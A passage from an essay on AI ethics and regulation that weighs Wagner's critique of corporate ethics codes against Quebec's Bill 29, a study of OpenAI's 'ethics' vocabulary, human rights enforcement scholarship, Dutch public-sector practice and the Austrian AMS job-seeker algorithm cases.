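Delacroix and Wagner's test case was Bill 29, which Quebec's justice minister introduced in June 2019. As they described it, the bill would have required a licence for work on certain autonomous computer systems, including software, if the work drew on engineering principles. The province's professional body for engineers, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, welcomed the bill because it took more account of newer fields such as software engineering. A coalition that included Microsoft, Element AI and an association of IT freelancers lobbied against the licence and proposed certification for "critical software" instead.

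Delacroix and Wagner liked the legal framework around the bill, because Quebec already had public disciplinary councils with rules set by law. But they thought the government had just copied the entry requirements for engineers, in terms so broad that they could cover almost any computing system. They suggested starting with a few high-risk uses, such as political campaigning during elections, and expanding slowly. They also criticised the bill for leaving computing to the engineers' order, with no place for other associations, and for ignoring the need for recognition between jurisdictions.

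The bill was already law when their article appeared, but without the part that interested them. It passed and came into force on 24 September 2020, according to the National Assembly of Québec's *Bill 29, An Act to amend the Professional Code and other provisions* (2020). The final text, in the Gazette officielle du Québec's *An Act to amend the Professional Code and other provisions* (2021), defines engineering broadly enough to include systems that store or transform information. But it reserves for engineers only work on a list of things such as buildings, bridges, dams and energy systems, and the list does not include software. It also provides that nothing in the Engineers Act prevents people from engaging in "information technology activities". The government can add other works to the list by regulation after consulting the engineers' order and the office that oversees the professions.

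Delacroix and Wagner called the bill a "live" example without mentioning this outcome. The final text does not explain why the software provision disappeared, so crediting the coalition would be a guess. Quebec never applied its licence to software developers, so Bill 29 provides no evidence on whether licensing makes them more accountable.

Licensing also has drawbacks that the article hardly discussed. When Alberta later moved to loosen its rules on the title "software engineer", Global News quoted the head of a technology business group as saying that postings for "software developers" attracted fewer and weaker applicants.

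### A revision or an extension?

Wagner returned to sanctions in *Accountability without Consequences* (2023), written with Andy Sanchez. They examine what technology ethics can learn from engineering disasters, including their history, their place in teaching and their effects on licensing. The title describes the gap Delacroix and Wagner had found in the ACM code, under which members have duties but may face no penalty for ignoring them.

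These later articles extend the 2018 view more than they revise it. Wagner's six criteria already included outside oversight, the involvement of those affected, and a clear relationship to existing law. The 2021 article proposes institutions that could provide these, and adds the sanctions that the criteria lacked. Delacroix and Wagner also keep the rule against substitution, writing that relying on professional bodies presupposes strong regulation from above and must not become an excuse for self-regulation. The biggest change is in the role of ethics, which in 2021 includes criticising the law as well as supplementing it.

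A licence for high-risk systems contrasts more sharply with Wagner's 2016 warning against regulating software development, because it would regulate that development. Delacroix and Wagner wanted to keep such licences narrow. This reduces the conflict between the two positions, but they did not discuss it.

### How OpenAI talks about ethics

Wagner's 2018 essay described companies that talked a great deal about ethics, but more recent evidence from one leading company, OpenAI, shows something different. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that used a form of the word "ethics". They counted terms for 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases into themes, and read the passages on ethics.

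Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 examined, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

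| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |

These are raw counts, so they would rise if OpenAI published more. They can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its actions. Still, neither problem could explain why "safety" was about a hundred times as common as "ethics" in 2024.

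Wilfley and colleagues concluded that they had found significant ethics washing, but their numbers do not establish that, because OpenAI hardly talked about ethics. The study also did not compare the company's words with its conduct or lobbying. A company could also use talk of "safety" to avoid regulation, but one would have to show that it did. Wagner's criteria would apply to a safety framework as they do to an ethics code.

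## Whether human rights law is more enforceable in practice

Wagner's main complaint about ethics codes is that people harmed by an AI system cannot enforce them. This favours human rights law only if those people can enforce that law, and several scholars who want stronger protection of rights doubt that they can.

### A law made for states

The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025) points out in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that human rights law developed mainly to control states, whereas companies develop and distribute most AI. He thinks this partly explains why courts have ruled so rarely on AI and human rights. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect rights, but Shany considers that framework arguably "under-effective", and attempts to turn it into a binding treaty have failed so far. Wagner would call the human rights policies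 of some of the largest AI companies thin, because they are too general to specify which rights apply to which products, and the companies tend not to offer an independent complaints procedure.

Wagner does not expect companies to enforce rights against themselves, and the Council of Europe study of 2018 gave that task to states, so a person's rights against a company are only as enforceable as the legislation that puts them into effect. Such legislation can work. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy activist, spent three years trying to get Meta to hand over all the personal data it held on him, and sued in 2014. According to SpaceDaily, the case went three times to Austria's supreme court and twice to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 he won a final, directly enforceable ruling that rejected Meta's claims of trade secrecy. An ethics code could not have forced Meta to hand over the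 data, but few people could keep up a lawsuit for eleven years.

Many people would never get as far as suing. Shany writes that the harms of AI are often so scattered and hard to see that enforcement by individual victims is "largely ineffective". Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, explain that the victim has to notice the harm and then prove it, even though the developer may keep the software secret and the system may combine many variables. Systems that tailor results to each person also make it harder to compare how people are treated. In the housing benefit example, Ana could point to a neighbour with the same rent and income, but someone who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job may not know that others have seen it.

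Orwat and colleagues conclude that laws that help people only after harm has happened are inadequate for AI, and that states also need preventive rules. Wagner would probably agree, since he wanted the European Commission to legislate before violations became frequent.

### Rights that leave much undecided

Preventive rules have to specify for developers in advance what counts as a risk to a right, and the rights themselves often do not settle this. Orwat and colleagues examined the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021. To apply such a law, somebody has to choose among competing ideas of fairness or human dignity and decide how to measure the risk and how much of it is acceptable. Judges usually make such choices case by case, after the fact, and their decisions are hard to turn into general product standards. Under the proposal, most providers of high-risk systems would have assessed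 their own compliance, so companies would have made some of these choices themselves.

This resembles the complaint that "be fair" in an ethics code can mean almost anything. But Orwat and colleagues don't recommend ethics codes as a replacement. They write that the codes can only offer inspiration, because they are not binding, differ greatly in the values they include and often give no reasons for the selection. Some may require less than existing law. In their view, case law on fundamental rights is a better guide, although courts in different countries do not always agree.

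*Do human rights frameworks identify AI's problems?* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that a framework can be too formal, closed and rigid to capture new problems. Both complaints can be true, because the list of rights changes slowly while the wording of each right is open. For example, Shany finds no general right to transparency in international human rights law. A person can derive one from the right to a fair hearing, or from the right to seek and receive information, but only in the situations those rights cover. The law also only partly protects people who want a human to make a decision about them, and Shany proposes a new right for this purpose.

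Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights. The experts he met broadly agreed that states were unlikely to conclude a global treaty, and they expected any such treaty to be "highly diluted", like the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Many of them thought it more realistic to begin with soft law, which Shany also recommends. His precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which became the basis for the two covenants of 1966.

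At first, then, Shany's bill would consist of what Wagner calls potential fundamental rights. It would still pass Wagner's test against substitution, because Shany wants it to guide the interpretation of existing treaties and lead to binding law later. But the covenants came eighteen years after the Declaration, and a bill that took as long to become binding would do little for a person refused a loan by an AI system next year.

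Scholars have not settled these questions. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights Law* (2026), a review of the academic literature, found that effective enforcement was one of the dominant themes. It listed four areas that most needed further work, including the role of private actors, the use of human rights impact assessments and the meaning of harm.

### When the powerful adopt the language of rights

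In her essay for *Technology Ethics in Action*, the philosopher Lily Hu cited Wagner as a critic of corporate ethics, then treated human rights with much the same suspicion, on political grounds. She mentioned the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people often see human rights as the "parents of law", with a moral authority above that of any government. But she relied more on the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that human rights became prominent in the 1970s because more ambitious plans for equality had failed. One such plan was the New International Economic Order, proposed in 1974, which would have redistributed wealth between countries and given each an equal vote on global matters.

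Hu's main example was American foreign policy. President Carter put human rights at the centre of his inaugural address in 1977. The Reagan administration kept the language in the 1980s, but its assistant secretary for human rights, Elliott Abrams, defended El Salvador's military government and pushed to give it more American aid. That government was responsible for an estimated 70,000 civilian deaths. Hu thought governments had used human rights to serve policies they already favoured, much as technology companies now did with ethics.

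Hu was more hopeful about ethics than about human rights. She wrote that critics of human rights had mostly given up on turning them into a programme for equality, while the meaning of tech ethics was still open. Employees at Google had made the company drop bids for military contracts, and she thought that a company that talks about ethics invites such demands.

Hu's history is a good reason to distrust a government that praises human rights. It is much weaker evidence about courts, which were not her subject. The British government also said it respected human rights, and the Strasbourg court still ruled against its DNA database. Her argument applies most to countries where nobody can bring the government before an independent court. Human rights law, which Wagner prefers, gives people little practical help in those countries.

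Companies can also influence the law before it binds them. In the same collection, Salomé Viljoen described how Amazon increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over four years before the state passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. In Washington state, the company's lobbyists got their wording into a law on biometric data, which then had little effect on Amazon's business. Both are ordinary laws rather than human rights treaties, but a company that weakens ordinary laws also weakens the rights that depend on them.

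Viljoen's account of Uber shows how a company can use compliance to protect its reputation. During a series of scandals in 2017, Uber's board hired a former US attorney general to investigate allegations of sexual harassment and a toxic workplace culture. The board changed how the company was run and removed its chief executive. Uber could then present itself as law-abiding while it kept using the pricing methods that drivers said kept their pay low. Wagner saw ethics as a way to avoid regulation, but a company can also use one area of law to draw attention away from another.

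### How Dutch data professionals use the rules

Some of the best evidence on whether legal rules change daily work comes from a study Wagner co-wrote. *Paper vs. practice* (Fest, Wieringa and Wagner, 2022) examined how legal and ethical frameworks influence people who work with data and algorithms in Dutch municipalities and the national police, including officials who write data policy and data scientists.

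Fest and colleagues chose two very different kinds of organisation. The police build most of their own algorithms, while municipalities tend to buy theirs from contractors. Between late 2018 and spring 2022, the researchers held three interviews with municipal staff and 21 with police staff, and wrote 97 sets of field notes, nearly all on municipalities. The municipal material covers 25 of the country's 352 municipalities. They do not say how many people they observed in total. Their evidence on the police consists mainly of what people said about their work, and their evidence on municipalities comes mainly from meetings and conversations, so small differences between the two are hard to interpret.

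In both places, they found a wide gap between everyday practice and the rules, both legal and ethical. Most interviewees knew of the rules and approved of them but did not use them regularly. One police employee did not concern himself with legislation because he assumed that whoever asked for a system had already checked that it was legal. Another said his team experimented first and went to the lawyers and the public prosecution service once something looked useful.

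The law also gave little guidance on many of the decisions they had to make, such as how often a system may be wrong before it is unfit for use. One police employee said that data scientists "generally just kind of make up" such limits. In one municipality, staff joked about a standard named after their supervisor, under which a result was good enough if she understood it and agreed. At a meeting about a new human rights impact assessment, a participant complained that lawyers tell a data scientist to follow a principle when the data scientist wants to know whether to "go left or right".

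Such assessments are supposed to close the gap, and many municipalities used them to look for discrimination and other conflicts with human rights. But a form can be too long to be useful. One municipal data protection officer said of a questionnaire on privacy risks, "it's great, but I won't use it". The same problem could arise under the EU's AI Act, because Article 27 provides for public bodies to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it.

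The researchers did find that legal rules, where they applied, had more effect than ethical guidelines, although they covered only a small part of the work. Organisations carried out legal rules through official procedures, such as screening employees, requiring approval from superiors and consulting privacy officers. Because these rules were not optional, people at every level were motivated to follow them. Staff found rules hardest to put into practice when no law backed them.

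The study weakens any claim that passing a law is enough to change what engineers do. Fest and colleagues conclude that high-level declarations on AI ethics, "and even legal regulation", have little direct effect on daily practice. They think another ethical framework would not help, and they want public bodies to build the existing legal and ethical questions into their routines instead of leaving them to lawyers. Wagner took a similar view with Delacroix in 2021, when he looked to professional standards for decisions that courts find hard to reach.

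The findings do not undermine Wagner's argument about remedies, because the researchers asked whether staff used the rules, not whether a person harmed by a system could win a case. If Ana's agency ignored the law when it built its fraud detection system, she could still challenge the cut in her benefit at a tribunal. Court cases can also influence practice indirectly. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Fest and colleagues report that the scandals over SyRI and child benefits had made public bodies more alert when introducing algorithms. They also found that public debate about ethics, law and human rights clearly influenced the staff, though in ways that were hard to trace.

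### The Austrian job seekers' algorithm

In 2016, Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing a system to estimate job seekers' prospects. Its advisers were due to start using it nationwide in January 2021. Wagner and several co-authors wrote about the system in 2020, and the data protection authority stopped it that same year. The dispute went through the courts until 2025.

According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the system calculated the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age, sex, nationality group, education, health, caring duties, occupation, employment history and the state of the regional job market, but not motivation, debts or housing problems. The result placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects.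 The service intended to give the most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. An adviser would discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final decision.

The data protection authority investigated on its own initiative, so no job seeker had to bring a case. In August 2020 it prohibited the processing from the start of 2021 unless the service could show a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the employment statute described the service's tasks only in general terms and did not authorise this kind of profiling. It also relied on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. The service's internal guidelines left the decision to the adviser, but the authority thought some advisers might simply adopt the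 score.

The service appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that the statute was sufficient and that Article 22 did not apply, because a human made the final decision. The authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on a similar question about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. On 7 December 2023 the EU court decided that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend.

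Two weeks later, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to job seekers. It agreed that the employment statute allowed the service to process the data, but held that an adviser's formal power to decide did not by itself take the system outside Article 22. If the score largely determined a person's group, the score itself counted as the decision, and the statute had no provision permitting it. The lower court had not established how much the score mattered, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned its judgment and the case started again.

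On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the service, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court found that advisers interviewed each person before assessing their prospects. The advisers had also been trained and were explicitly allowed to correct the score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, so the authority could file only an extraordinary one.

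By then the service had no system to use. It had deleted everything in autumn 2020 because the authority's decision also prohibited it from storing the data. Its head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at about 2.5 million euros and said the service would not revive the project. Because of the deletion, nobody will learn how advisers would have behaved once they had to use the scores every day. Training and a right to correct the score make advisers less likely to merely approve the software's result, the problem the Council of Europe experts had feared in 2018, but an adviser with little time might still do so.

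The case supports Wagner on the point that matters most to him, because a public authority stopped another public body from introducing an algorithm nationwide. An ethics board inside the employment service could only have advised against the system. The authority also acted before the system became compulsory and without waiting for a victim to sue, which answers part of Shany's objection to enforcement by individuals.

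But the ban was lawful only if the authority had interpreted the regulation correctly, and after five years the court decided it had not. Kopf could fairly complain that his service had lost its work over a breach it did not commit. If the court had decided the other way, the early ban would have spared job seekers five years of unlawful scoring. A regulator that can act quickly will sometimes be wrong, but waiting for a final judgment may mean acting too late.

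The authority also enforced data protection law, which gives effect to one right in the EU Charter, and did not base its ban on discrimination. The litigation was therefore about the legal basis and the role of the advisers. It did not settle whether a public service may lower a woman's score because of her sex or caring duties, the question a job seeker in Ana's position would most want a court to answer.
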